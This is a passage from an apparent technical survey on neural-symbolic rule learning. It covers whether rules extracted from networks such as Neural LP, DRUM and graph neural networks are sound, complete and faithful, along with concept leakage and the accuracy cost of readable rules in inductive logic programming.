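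In another test, the images contained coloured shapes and the system had no ready-made predicates. It learned rules with unnamed placeholders, and a language model then named each placeholder from sample images. One target pattern consists of two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair have the same shape, but only one pair also matches in colour. One learned rule covered triangles of different colours, and another covered circles of different colours. The researchers merged them into a rule about any two objects with the same shape and different colours. The merged rule is easy to read, but it also covers squares, which neither original rule did. It also ignores the pair with matching colours, so it accepts some images it should reject.

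### A new rule for every input

Part of the problem is easier with text, because a program can check exactly whether the word "awesome" appears at least twice in a review. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2022) uses conditions like this in SELOR, a method for converting an existing neural network into one that explains its predictions. SELOR replaces the network's final layer with a rule generator. For each review, the generator picks a few conditions that are true of it to form a rule, such as that it contains "amazing", "relaxing" and "comfortable". A second network, the estimator, receives only this rule and predicts whether the review is positive, so the rest of the review can affect the prediction only through the choice of rule.

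The estimator trains first, on a sample of 10,000 possible rules. It learns how many training reviews each rule matches and what share of them are positive. SELOR turns these figures into a confidence. If a rule matches $n$ reviews, $n_+$ of them positive, and there are $K$ classes, its confidence is

$$\frac{n_+ + \beta}{n + K\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is a number that SELOR learns. With two classes and $\beta = 1$, a rule that is right for 90 of 100 reviews gets a confidence of 0.89, but a rule that is right for the only review it matches gets just 0.67. The generator then trains to choose rules that give the correct label a high confidence. Nobody has to supply model explanations, but users decide what kinds of conditions the rules may contain.

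The conversion barely reduced accuracy. Lee and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks true cases above false ones. Over five combinations of dataset and network, SELOR averaged 77.97 out of 100 and the original networks averaged 77.98. Individual results varied more, with a loss of about two points for one network on clickbait news and a gain of almost two on predicting people's incomes.

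They also measured what they call human precision, the share of explanations that people accept as reasonable grounds for the prediction. Nine native English speakers each judged explanations for 50 business reviews and 50 income records. They rated 94.4% of SELOR's explanations as good for the reviews and 90.7% for the income records, compared with 89.8% and 42.7% for LIME. The raters judged only whether the reasons made sense, so these scores don't show whether the network relied on them.

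How the generator chooses a rule remains opaque. If a review contains both "great" and "bland", a rule built on "great" predicts a positive review, and one built on "bland" predicts a negative one. Both conditions are true, so the generator's choice between them determines the prediction. It chooses using a large neural network that processes the whole review, and the explanation does not show how. The network may in effect have classified the review as negative from its overall tone and then picked a word that leads to that label.

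In one of their own experiments, the researchers noticed that SELOR's explanations for many positive reviews included the word "vegas", and they banned it from the rules for 169 such reviews. In some cases the generator switched to "las", and in others to a more sensible word such as "worth". At least one correct prediction became wrong. Users can therefore steer SELOR without retraining it, but they still can't see why it chose "vegas".

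### Detectors that respond to more than their names

The same worry applies to individual predicates in image models. Concept bottleneck models are networks that first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. They can suffer from concept leakage, which is unrelated to label leakage. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) describes concept leakage as predicted concepts carrying information about the answer beyond whether each concept is present.

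Suppose the vehicle detector outputs 0.97 for moving cars and 0.83 for parked ones. Both values mean "vehicle", so the detector makes no mistakes. But if the next stage learns that only values above 0.9 indicate danger, the decision depends on movement, while the explanation mentions only a vehicle. High accuracy on the concepts therefore doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted values. If the second classifier predicts the answer better, the predicted values must contain extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) finds that leakage is common when the list of concepts lacks something the task needs, as the list in the road example lacks "moving".

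Rounding every value to yes or no removes this hidden channel. In Park's tests, rounding lowered accuracy only slightly, from 69.6% to 68.8% on one standard image set and from 39.3% to 38.0% on a harder one. Traditional ILP systems already need yes-or-no facts, but differentiable rule learners often train on the graded values.

Rounding a predicate's output to yes or no doesn't help if the predicate detects something other than what it is named for. *VisionLogic* (2025), which looks for predicates inside image networks, found one that responds to both fox ears and church tops, possibly because both are triangular. Anyone who had seen only the fox pictures would have given it the wrong name.

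Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, tested whether systems that learn concepts and rules together end up with the intended ones. One of these systems, Deep Symbolic Learning, received pairs of handwritten digits and had to learn a symbol for each digit and a table of rules for combining them. It never saw the digits' labels. In one task the answer was the sum of the two digits, and in the other it was only whether the sum was odd:

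| F1 of Deep Symbolic Learning | Sum | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Digits recognised | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Rules, when given the true digits | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The sums are enough to identify the digits. For example, only two zeros add up to 0, which identifies the zeros, and a sum of 1 then identifies the ones. Whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each digit is odd, so for that task the system can use one symbol for all the even digits and another for all the odd ones. The scores suggest that it merged them in roughly this way. A reader who took the symbols for digits would get correct answers with nonsensical reasons. The low scores are slightly unfair, since "odd" and "even" are good concepts for this task, but someone would have to work out that the symbols mean this.

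Supplying the correct rule didn't solve the problem. Another system that had the rule from the start scored 0.99 on the answers but only 0.43 on the digits. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that a driving system could similarly confuse pedestrians with red lights, since both mean that the car has to stop. The car would stop correctly, but the explanation would be wrong. If somebody then added a rule that ambulances may pass red lights, an ambulance using the system could hit and kill a pedestrian.

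Labelling the concepts helped in their experiments, while several methods that work without labels did not improve the concepts or rules. A few labels may be enough. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) gave their models a handful of labelled examples to compare new inputs with, and the models learned the intended concepts much better, both on artificial puzzles and on real driving scenes. This brings back a little of the supervision that NeurRL was designed to avoid, but without any labels, a predicate's name is only a guess about what its detector responds to.

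## Do rules extracted from a neural rule learner match what it computes?

In systems such as Neural LP and DRUM, the network makes the predictions, and a separate procedure extracts rules from its weights after training. The extracted rules are therefore a second model, whose predictions may differ from the network's. Because the facts come from a knowledge graph rather than from detectors that could be misnamed, any mismatch arises between the weights and the rules.

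Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik point out in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022) that researchers had mostly judged extracted rules by reading them. This is a poor test of whether the rules match what the network computes. The rule that a sister's daughter is a niece looks right because it is true of families, and it would look right even if the network made its predictions another way.

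### Sound, complete and faithful

Let $D$ be any dataset, which here means a finite set of facts. Write $T_M(D)$ for the facts that a network $M$ predicts from $D$, and $T_R(D)$ for the facts that a rule set $R$ derives from $D$ in one round. The rules are sound for the network if

$$T_R(D) \subseteq T_M(D) \quad \text{for every dataset } D$$

and complete for it if

$$T_M(D) \subseteq T_R(D) \quad \text{for every dataset } D$$

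Extracted rules are sound if they derive only what the network predicts, and complete if they derive all of it. Rules that are both are faithful.

Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, give a medical example. Suppose a network receives these facts and predicts that Alice has flu:

```
indicates(fever, flu).      indicates(fever, tuberculosis).
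has_symptom(alice, fever).  contact(alice, bob).
diagnose(bob, flu).
```

Someone might explain the prediction with this rule:

```
diagnose(X, Y) :- has_symptom(X, S), indicates(S, Y).
```

The rule does derive flu for Alice, but it also derives tuberculosis, which the network does not predict, so the rule is unsound. A rule that fits the network better also requires Alice to have met somebody with the same diagnosis:

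```
diagnose(X, Y) :- has_symptom(X, S), indicates(S, Y),
                  contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y).
```

If the rule set contained nothing that derived flu for Alice, it would be incomplete, and her doctor would get no explanation at all.

Soundness must hold for every dataset, so it is much stricter than fidelity, which is only the share of tested inputs on which the rules and the network agree. A single counterexample refutes soundness, and even a million agreements in a row don't establish it. Neither property shows that the rules are true, because rules that faithfully match a bad network are also bad.

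### Why two paths can count for more than one

Neural LP's scores add up over paths, as the example of Hugo's adoption showed. For a possible link between X and Y, the score is

$$\text{score}(X,Y) = \sum_r c_r \times n_r(X,Y)$$

Here $c_r$ is the confidence of the chain rule $r$, and $n_r(X,Y)$ is the number of paths from X to Y that match the rule's body. The user sets a prediction threshold, and the network predicts every link that scores above it.

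Tena Cucala and colleagues built a tiny network to show what follows from this. In family terms, it has only one rule, that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The rule's confidence is 0.5 and the prediction threshold is 0.75. Start with two facts:

```
parent(clara, fay).   parent(fay, hugo).
```

One path leads from Clara to Hugo, so the score is 0.5 and the network predicts nothing. Now add the path through Gus:

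```
parent(clara, gus).   parent(gus, hugo).
```

With two paths the score is 1.0, and the network predicts that Clara is Hugo's grandparent.

No set of extracted rules matches the network here. The grandparent rule derives the link from the first two facts alone, but the network predicts nothing from those two. If we leave the rule out, no extracted rule explains the link that the network predicts from all four facts.

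A cleverer set of Datalog rules can't help either. Suppose some Datalog program were faithful to this network. From the four facts, it would have to derive `grandparent(clara, hugo)`. Now replace Gus's name with Fay's everywhere. Two of the facts become duplicates of the other two, so only the original two remain. Any condition that held before the replacement still holds after it, so the program still derives `grandparent(clara, hugo)`. But the network predicts nothing from those two facts, so the program is not sound after all. (A program could mention Gus by name to block this step. But it can name only finitely many people, and the argument works just as well with someone it doesn't name.)

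A Datalog rule can require a Z1 and a Z2 who are both children of Clara and parents of Hugo, but both can be Fay. The rule can therefore check whether a path exists but can't count paths.

Whether counting paths is a flaw depends on the subject. It makes no sense for grandparents, since one path is enough to show that someone is a grandparent. But Wang and colleagues describe a DRUM network that predicts flu only for people who have met at least two flu patients, which is a sensible use of evidence. Even when the network's predictions are right, the mismatch between the rules and the network is a problem for anyone who reads the rules as an account of what it computes.

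### Sound rules that explain very little

Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are sound if the extraction threshold, the confidence a rule must exceed to be included, is at least as high as the prediction threshold. A single match of such a rule raises the score above the prediction threshold, and the other terms in the sum can't lower it because Neural LP's confidences are never negative.

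The guarantee no longer holds with a lower extraction threshold. In the earlier Neural LP example, the grandparent rule for a mother's mother had a confidence of 0.42, the rule for a father's mother had 0.28, and the other two rules had less. Clara is the mother of Nina's father, Gus, so the grandparent link from Clara to Nina scores 0.28. If the prediction threshold is 0.3, the network doesn't predict this link. But if the user extracts every rule above 0.15, the extracted rules include the one for a father's mother, which derives the link.

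Raising the extraction threshold to 0.3 removes that rule and makes the list sound, but leaves only the rule about a mother's mother. If another of Clara's sons adopted Nina, two paths would add up to 0.56, so the network would predict the link, but the remaining rule would not derive it. The theorem guarantees soundness but not completeness. Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding results for DRUM.

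To measure how much the missing rules matter in practice, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP on 12 datasets. Four each came from FB15K-237 (the Freebase test set with 237 relations), NELL-995 (a graph of general facts) and WN18RR (a graph of word meanings). They set the two thresholds equal, which gives the largest rule set that the theorem guarantees to be sound. Then they applied the network and the rules to the same test facts and counted how many of the network's predictions the rules also derived.

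On FB15K-237 and NELL-995, the rules often derived less than 3% of the predictions. On WN18RR they typically derived between 5% and 30%. The highest share for any dataset and threshold was 54%, and at a threshold of 0.5 the rules derived practically nothing on any of the 12 datasets. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on DRUM, and its rules derived less than 7% of the predictions on every dataset and at every threshold.

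The networks could learn rules of up to three steps. Coverage is low because each rule's confidence is a product of seven numbers, which are typically below 0.5. Since 0.5 to the seventh power is about 0.008, hardly any rule passes a threshold of 0.01 on its own, but many weak rules and repeated paths can pass it together.

The coverage figures include wrong predictions as well as right ones, so the rules may cover a larger share of the correct predictions. Even so, a user who asked why Neural LP or DRUM predicted a particular link would usually find no rule on the list that derives it, although each listed rule does produce a prediction whenever it applies.

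Some newer rule learners still have this difficulty. *GLIDR* (2025) learns branching rules and extracts them by keeping the most probable predicates at each position. No single version of this heuristic worked best for all rules. For one extracted `niece` rule, the network seems to have converged halfway between a rule for uncles and a rule for aunts.

### Replacing sums with maxima

Since adding up paths causes the mismatch, one repair is to stop adding. Tena Cucala and colleagues changed Neural LP so that it takes the highest value wherever it previously took a sum. Where ordinary matrix multiplication adds up the products of matching entries, their version, called max-Neural-LP, keeps only the largest product:

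$$(A \otimes B)_{ij} = \max_k \; A_{ik} \times B_{kj}$$

The score of a link is then the confidence of the strongest rule that connects the two objects. In the example with Clara and Hugo, the score is 0.5 with either one path or two.

This makes faithful rules easy to extract. The network predicts a link exactly when at least one matching rule has a confidence above the prediction threshold. If extraction uses the same threshold, it lists exactly the rules that can produce a prediction, so the extracted rules and the network always agree.

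With this change, max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score (out of 100) than Neural LP on 11 of the 12 datasets and scored 0.2 points lower on the other. On one version of NELL-995, F1 rose from 12.3 to 60.7. But neither system scored above 16.3 on WN18RR.

A faithful rule set may still be far too long to read. The best prediction threshold for max-Neural-LP was typically around 0.00001, and the confidences of all the rules for one relation add up to about 1, so nearly 100,000 rules could pass that threshold. Each prediction still has a short explanation, which is the strongest rule that applies.

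### Rules that can count

The other repair leaves the network alone and gives the rules a way to count. Wang and colleagues extend Datalog with conditions that two variables must stand for different objects. The DRUM network that requires two flu patients then has a faithful rule:

```
diagnose(X, Y) :- contact(X, P), contact(X, Q), P != Q,
                  diagnose(P, Y), diagnose(Q, Y).
```

They prove that every DRUM network has a faithful set of such rules and give an algorithm that finds it. The rules never need to count without limit, because a pattern with confidence $c$ passes the prediction threshold $\beta$ by itself after

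$$\left\lfloor \frac{\beta}{c} \right\rfloor + 1$$

matches, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a confidence of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.75, that is two matches. But with a confidence of 0.008 it is 94. For a two-step pattern, the corresponding rule has 188 ordinary conditions and 4,371 more to make sure that no two of the 94 people in the middle are the same.

The number of rules is an even bigger obstacle. Matches of different patterns can add up to a prediction, so the algorithm has to try every combination of match counts. Suppose a graph has 12 relations. DRUM can follow each in both directions, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 two-step patterns. If the algorithm considers zero, one or two matches of each pattern, it has 3^576 combinations to check, a number with 275 digits.

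Wang and colleagues therefore offer a version that needs less computation but works for only one fixed dataset. For every fact the network predicts, it collects all the paths between the two objects, counts how often each pattern occurs, and turns the result into a rule. These rules are sound for every dataset, and they derive all the network's predictions on the fixed one. Extraction took less than three minutes on each benchmark. This is the guarantee that matters to somebody who wants to understand one decision, although Wang and colleagues concede that rules with so many conditions may be hard to interpret.

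They also tried restricting DRUM in the same way as Neural LP. DRUM sums over the paths within each sub-model and then over the sub-models. SMDRUM replaces the sums within each sub-model with maxima but still adds the sub-models' scores. It can't count paths, but it can combine different ones, as in the rule that requires Alice to have both a fever and a sick contact. Extracting all its rules can still take exponential time. MMDRUM replaces every sum with a maximum. Its rules are quick to extract, but each is a single chain, so it can't learn that somebody who was born in a country and lives there is a citizen. That rule needs two separate links between the person and the country.

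The cost of these restrictions varies a great deal between datasets:

| F1, out of 100 | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, version 2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| NELL-995, version 1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995, version 4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| FB15K-237, version 4 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| Family relations | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

On version 2 of WN18RR, the unrestricted network, DRUM, made no false predictions on the test cases, whereas only 57% of MMDRUM's predictions were right. Adding up evidence apparently helped DRUM reject weak cases. On version 1 of NELL-995, MMDRUM made no false predictions, but it found only 19% of the true links, compared with 76% for DRUM. The restriction helped on family relations. Many of the more complicated rules SMDRUM learned there were irrelevant, and Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Under one of these rules, X is a sister of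 Y if X is a sister of one of Y's sisters and also of somebody whose brother is Y.

Faithful rules can expose mistakes in a network that accuracy would not reveal. This is among the ten strongest rules from MMDRUM:

```
sister(X, Y) :- daughter(X, Z), mother(Z, Y).
```

This definition of a sister is plausible but flawed, because it doesn't require X and Y to be different people. Fay is Clara's daughter and Clara is Fay's mother, so the rule makes Fay her own sister. MMDRUM's rules are faithful, so its network must make the same mistake. With an ordinary DRUM network, we could not be sure that a flaw in a rule was also a flaw in the network.

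### Accurate networks without a single sound rule

Graph neural networks, which are widely used on knowledge graphs, are not built to resemble chains of rules as Neural LP and DRUM are. Such a network gives every object a list of numbers. In each layer, it updates an object's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours, using different weights for different relations. After the last layer, it predicts every fact that scores above a threshold.

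The weights can be negative, which breaks the link with plain Datalog, where new facts never remove a conclusion. Suppose a network predicts `has_child(X)` by adding 2 for each child and subtracting 1 for each sibling, with a threshold of 1. Clara has two children and one sibling, so she scores 3, and the network predicts that she has a child. A woman with one child and two siblings scores 0, so the network doesn't predict that she has a child. The rule that a parent has a child is therefore unsound for this network. Adding conditions to the rule can't make it sound, because we can take a person who meets them all and keep adding siblings until her score falls below the threshold.

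Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, turned this idea into a test. If some pattern of extra facts can push an output down without limit, no Datalog rule for that output is sound. They trained R-GCN, a popular graph network, under conditions that should have been ideal, then applied the test. Six of their datasets contained many facts generated with very simple rules, such as "if one relation holds between X and Y, so does another". R-GCN learned to predict these facts with 92.2% to 99.7% accuracy. Yet every output of every trained network failed the test, so no Datalog rule was sound, including the rules that had generated the data.

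Morris and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that accuracy is a good measure for such models. That seems right if accuracy is supposed to show that a network has learned a rule. But soundness is a demanding standard, because it rules out even a rule that fails only for people with 10,000 siblings, which would still be a good explanation of nearly every real decision. The theorem shows that enough extra facts always exist, but not that a few are enough. Morris and colleagues list looser definitions of soundness as future work.

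They fix this by setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. New facts can then never lower a score, so sound rules become possible. On the datasets generated with simple rules, accuracy stayed about the same or rose, and between 52% and 100% of those rules became sound.

The repair fails when the data contain exceptions. On a dataset where some of the generating rules included a "not", accuracy fell from 89.0% to 66.9%. A compromise that removes only the smallest weights gave results in between. At its strictest setting, accuracy was 69.6%, and 30% of the generating rules without a "not" were sound.

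### Checking a rule on every dataset at once

Soundness is a claim about infinitely many datasets, but for networks without negative weights, a few small tests can establish it. To check the grandparent rule, we invent three people for X, Y and Z, give the network only the two `parent` facts in the rule's body, and see whether it predicts that X is Y's grandparent. We repeat this for each case in which some of the variables stand for the same person, making five tests in all. If the network passes all five, the rule is sound, because any dataset in which the body holds contains one of these five datasets under other names. Changing the names doesn't affect the network's score, and adding facts can't lower it.

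*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, by Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), applies such checks to a more common kind of network. Earlier work covered only networks that predict new links between objects that some fact already connects. Many practical systems compute a list of numbers for each object and pass any two lists to a scoring function, which rates how plausible a link between the two objects is. The checks still work if higher numbers can never lower this rating. Scoring functions such as RESCAL and DistMult meet this condition if all their weights are non-negative, but those that measure a distance between the two objects, such as TransE and RotatE, cannot meet it with any weights. With functions that meet the condition, performance fell slightly or improved, and the researchers extracted many sound rules.

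Networks that average over neighbours are harder to explain. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) shows that such a network can predict a property for an object exactly when at least half of its neighbours have that property. No formula of first-order logic, which is far more expressive than Datalog, can state this condition.

They also prove that the ordinary rules that are sound for such networks are extremely crude. A sound rule without negation or upper limits reduces to rules that mention only an object's own properties and which kinds of links it has. For example, suppose it is a sound rule that anyone with a child who is a doctor is proud. If a person has one child who is a doctor and a thousand who are not, the share of doctors among the children is almost zero, but the network must still predict that the person is proud.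 It therefore predicts pride for anyone with a child, and the condition about doctors is redundant.

Two networks can give equally good answers but differ in how well simple rules describe them. The dataset WN-sym was generated with rules stating that certain relations hold in both directions. Morris and colleagues found that all of these rules were sound for a network that adds up the values of each node's neighbours and has no negative weights. An averaging network also reached 100% accuracy on WN-sym, but Morris and Horrocks found almost no sound rules for it.

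Morris and Horrocks can construct a sound rule that derives any single prediction of an averaging network without negative weights. The rule describes everything within the network's reach, such as the object's properties, its neighbours and their properties. It also requires that there are no further neighbours, because they could dilute the average. On a dataset about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average, or 11 when the researchers used a simpler sound rule wherever one existed. A rule with 25 conditions comes close to restating the case it is meant to explain.

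The short rules were more revealing. Some were sensible, such as that research assistants are graduate students. But some networks had also learned that everything is a publication, which Morris and Horrocks attribute to the lack of links to publications in the data. The averaging networks without negative weights had an accuracy of 91.5% on this dataset, a figure that doesn't reveal that some of them classify every student and department as a publication.

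*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies the same question for neural networks in general, as a formal decision problem. Given a rule of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one", the task is to decide whether the rule holds for every input.

### Obeying a rule is not the same as computing it

A network can also be "logical" if its predictions follow given rules. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) proposes the Rule Violation Score to measure this. Suppose the right answer to "Whose wife is Alice?" is Emmanuel. One model answers Christopher, who has a child with Alice, and another answers Daniel, her brother. Both errors lower ordinary accuracy equally, but only "Daniel" breaks the rule that nobody marries a sibling.

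The score treats strict rules and rules with exceptions differently. For a strict rule, it is the number of times the predictions contradict the rule. For a rule with exceptions, it is

$$\frac{\text{share of cases in which the predictions contradict the rule}}{\text{share of cases in which the data contradict the rule}}$$

so a score of 3 means that the predictions break the rule three times as often as the data do.

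In a test on family relations, the graph network CompGCN ranked the right answers higher than UniKER did, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.912 against 0.874. UniKER combines a neural method with rules. But CompGCN's predictions contradicted each strict rule 426 times on average, compared with 62.5 times for UniKER. On FB15K-237, CompGCN and the rule learner AnyBURL ranked answers about equally well, but CompGCN averaged 47.7 contradictions per rule and AnyBURL averaged 1.1.

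These figures depend on the quality of the rules, and on FB15K-237 many of the rules are weak. Delplanque and colleagues took 509 rules from Neural LP. Under one of them, any place that contains an area is that area's administrative parent. The data contradict this in 88% of the cases that can be checked, so a model that breaks a rule like this may be right.

More importantly, the score does not measure whether the rules describe how the network works, and it covers only one set of predictions. A network could obey the constraint against marrying siblings on every test question only because no question involved such a marriage. MMDRUM's rule for sisters, by contrast, faithfully describes its network but breaks the constraint that nobody is her own sister.

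Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026) use "faithful" for another property in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*. They ask whether a model ranks statements that follow from a knowledge base above statements that are merely possible, and those above statements that contradict it. None of the seven models they tested met all their criteria. A model could meet them even if no one could extract a rule from it, because the criteria concern only the order of its scores.

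## How much accuracy do readable rules cost?

Restricting a neural rule learner so that its rules are faithful sometimes lowers its accuracy and sometimes raises it. Requiring rules that people can read has similarly mixed effects. It can lower accuracy in three ways: the user may set the limit on rule size too low, the rule language may be unable to express the right rule, or the search may run out of time. An accuracy score doesn't show which of these caused a loss, though each needs a different remedy.

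### Size, language and time

A size limit reduces accuracy when the correct definition is long. With only `father` and `mother`, a definition of grandparents needs four rules. If the user allows three, the learner will miss one kind of grandparent however many examples it gets. *Learning Big Logical Rules by Joining Small Rules* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that builds rules with more than 100 atoms. It was far more accurate than existing systems in tests that included game playing and drug design. So some problems may have accurate rules that are too long for anyone to follow.

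Some definitions are beyond a plain rule language at any length. Suppose we want a rule for parents whose children are all doctors. In Datalog new facts never remove a conclusion, but here one more child who isn't a doctor should remove it. The learner needs both `not` and an invented predicate:

```
all_doctors(X) :- parent(X, Y), not inv(X).
inv(X)         :- parent(X, Z), not doctor(Z).
```

Here `inv` holds for anyone with at least one child who isn't a doctor. Cerna and Cropper (2024) built an ILP system that combines negation and predicate invention to learn rules of this kind, and found that the combination can improve accuracy.

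The simplest limit is time. In *HyDI*, the chemistry project, Popper was run three times on each class of molecules, with different settings and a limit of 60 seconds per run. For 149 of the 825 classes, none of the runs produced a rule.

A missing predicate can also make a rule too long. Diterpenes, one of HyDI's classes, are terpenes with exactly 20 carbon atoms, and HyDI has no predicate for counting atoms. If its language had a `!=` condition, a rule could require 20 different carbon atoms. It would need 40 conditions to state that each one is a carbon atom in the molecule, and another 190 to state that no two are the same. HyDI allows at most eight conditions per rule. The rule would also accept a molecule with 21 carbon atoms. A single predicate for the number of carbon atoms would solve the problem.

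### Learning from examples that contain mistakes

When some labels are wrong, a system that must fit every example has to add conditions or whole rules for them, and these additions may cause errors on new cases. Zhang and colleagues list poor handling of noise among the drawbacks of symbolic methods. In *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (2024), Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues call this criticism of ILP unfounded, because most ILP systems can learn from noisy data. But they concede that those systems struggle with recursion and don't guarantee the best rule set, while the newer systems that do better at both needed examples without mistakes.

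Their own system, MaxSynth, extends Popper to cover both. It uses minimum description length (MDL), a criterion that prefers the rule set with the lowest

$$\text{cost} = \text{size} + \text{false negatives} + \text{false positives}$$

Size is the number of atoms. A false negative is a positive example that the rules don't entail, and a false positive is a negative example that they entail.

If the MDL score is the number of atoms plus the number of errors, a rule set with 4 atoms and 3 errors scores 7, and one with 12 atoms and no errors scores 12. MDL selects the lower score, so it selects the shorter rule set. With a hundred times as much data and the same error rates, the shorter set would make 300 errors and score 304, while the exact set would still score 12. MDL would select the exact set once the shorter one made more than eight errors.

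If the three errors were instead typing mistakes in the labels, the eight extra atoms only memorise three bad labels. With a hundred times the data, there are about 300 bad labels. The longer rule set fails to match 297 of them, for a description length of 309, while the short one has a description length of 304 and remains the better choice. MDL can therefore distinguish a real pattern from a collection of mistakes with enough data, but not with little data.

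With too few examples, MDL, which selects the rule set with the lowest score, can choose an empty rule set over the correct one. In the family tree, the empty rule set has no atoms but misses all seven positive examples, so it scores 7. Without `parent` or an invented predicate, the correct definition of grandparent has 12 atoms and scores 12. A second family of the same shape would raise the empty rule set's score to 14 and leave the definition's at 12, so MDL would then select the definition.

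Because MaxSynth tolerates errors, it can't prune as the original Popper does when a rule set entails a negative example. A more general rule set might entail more additional positive examples than negative ones. Instead, MaxSynth discards rule sets that are too large for their accuracy to make up for their size. Suppose there are seven positive examples and a rule set has three false positives. Any more general rule set also has at least three, so if it has more than four atoms, its atoms and errors add up to more than the seven errors of the empty rule set. Hocquette and colleagues found that discarding rule sets this way can cut learning times by 99%, and that MaxSynth copes with moderate noise, up to about 30%.

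MDL treats one atom as equal to one error, which is convenient but has no deep justification. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, measure both in bits. They imagine sending someone the rules and then the examples, and look for the rule set that makes the whole message shortest. Common predicates take fewer bits than rare ones, which favours general rules.

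The message must also specify which of the cases covered by the rules are the examples. In the paper's toy problem about the numbers 0 to 9, a rule for primes covers four numbers, and picking out three examples from those four takes 2 bits. If a rule covered all ten numbers, it would take almost 7 bits. Without this part of the message, MDL has a problem when all the examples are positive, because the shortest message then uses a rule set that classifies everything as positive.

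Sharma and colleagues compared the two criteria by scoring 10,000 random rule sets per task with each and testing the best-scoring ones. They found no significant difference on 30 standard tasks. Minimum message length did better when examples were few or unbalanced, by 6.8 percentage points when the learner had a single example. But it requires the user to estimate the rules' accuracy in advance, and the researchers' system isn't guaranteed to find the best rule set.

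### What happens when the learner stops caring about size?

Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, ran Popper with seven different criteria on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains. They set no time limit, so every result is the best rule set by the criterion in question, and running out of time plays no part. Three of the criteria did best overall:

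| Criterion | Mean accuracy | Domains ranked first (with ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 88% | 7 |
| Fewest errors, then smallest size | 87% | 15 |
| MDL | 83% | 10 |

The top two rows differ only in whether the learner picks the shortest among equally good rule sets. Picking the shortest lowered accuracy by one point on average and made no difference in many domains. It helped with recursive programs and on artificial problems, which people tend to design around simple rules. It had no significant effect overall on real-world data, though it lowered accuracy by 4 points on a set of tasks about Alzheimer's drugs.

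MDL goes further and accepts extra errors in exchange for fewer atoms. Whether this improves accuracy depends mostly on the amount of data. In domains with more than 100 positive examples, MDL produced short rules and was also the most accurate of the seven criteria. With fewer than ten it did badly, for the same reason as in the family tree. On a dataset about a university department, the criterion in the middle row chose a rule set with five atoms that covers five positive examples and two negative ones. MDL rejects this rule set because it removes five false negatives but adds five atoms and two false positives, seven in total.

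No criterion was the most accurate on every task. On a task about even numbers, MDL reached 85% and the other two reached 100%, but on the Alzheimer's tasks MDL was the most accurate, at 71%. Hocquette and Cropper recommend trying MDL alongside plain error minimisation when there are many positive examples.

### Counting atoms is a crude measure of readability

Researchers usually report the number of rules or atoms as a stand-in for readability, because these are easy to count. But four rules of three atoms each have the same total size as one rule of twelve, even though a person can understand a decision made by one of the shorter rules by reading three atoms instead of twelve. Max-Neural-LP is an extreme case, because its rule sets are huge but each explanation is a single rule.

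The count also ignores vocabulary. This is a slightly simplified version of a rule that HyDI's developers accept as good for a class called 6β-hydroxy steroids:

```
beta_steroid(M) :- has_atom(M, A), steroid_position_6(A), code_R(A).
```

The rule has only four atoms, but it means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what the R code is. An invented predicate may also shorten a definition but leave the reader to guess what `inv` means.

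Rule sets can sometimes be shortened without losing accuracy. On a set of list-processing tasks, Hocquette and Cropper found that the longer rule sets contained conditions that didn't affect which examples the rules covered.

### Must a readable model be less accurate?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, partly because many different models usually predict about equally well on a limited dataset. If there are enough of these models, at least one is likely to be readable. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts re-arrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS.

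This depends on having good features. Those rules are short because somebody had already reduced each person's history to a few meaningful facts, such as the number of previous offences. Nobody could write a rule that short about the pixels of a scanned court file. Rudin limits the claim to data with meaningful features, so the two sides disagree less than the word "myth" suggests. They still disagree about how often such features exist and how much accuracy readable rules lose without them.

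For tables of meaningful features, the evidence mostly supports Rudin's view. For example, Phua's rule about glucose and age predicted diabetes better than every competing method, though the system that produced it did worse on average than the best of them. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) are less optimistic about simple models. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, they note that single decision trees often predict poorly on new cases, and that combining many trees fixes this but makes the model unreadable. Their method trains such an ensemble and then picks a short list of rules from its branches.

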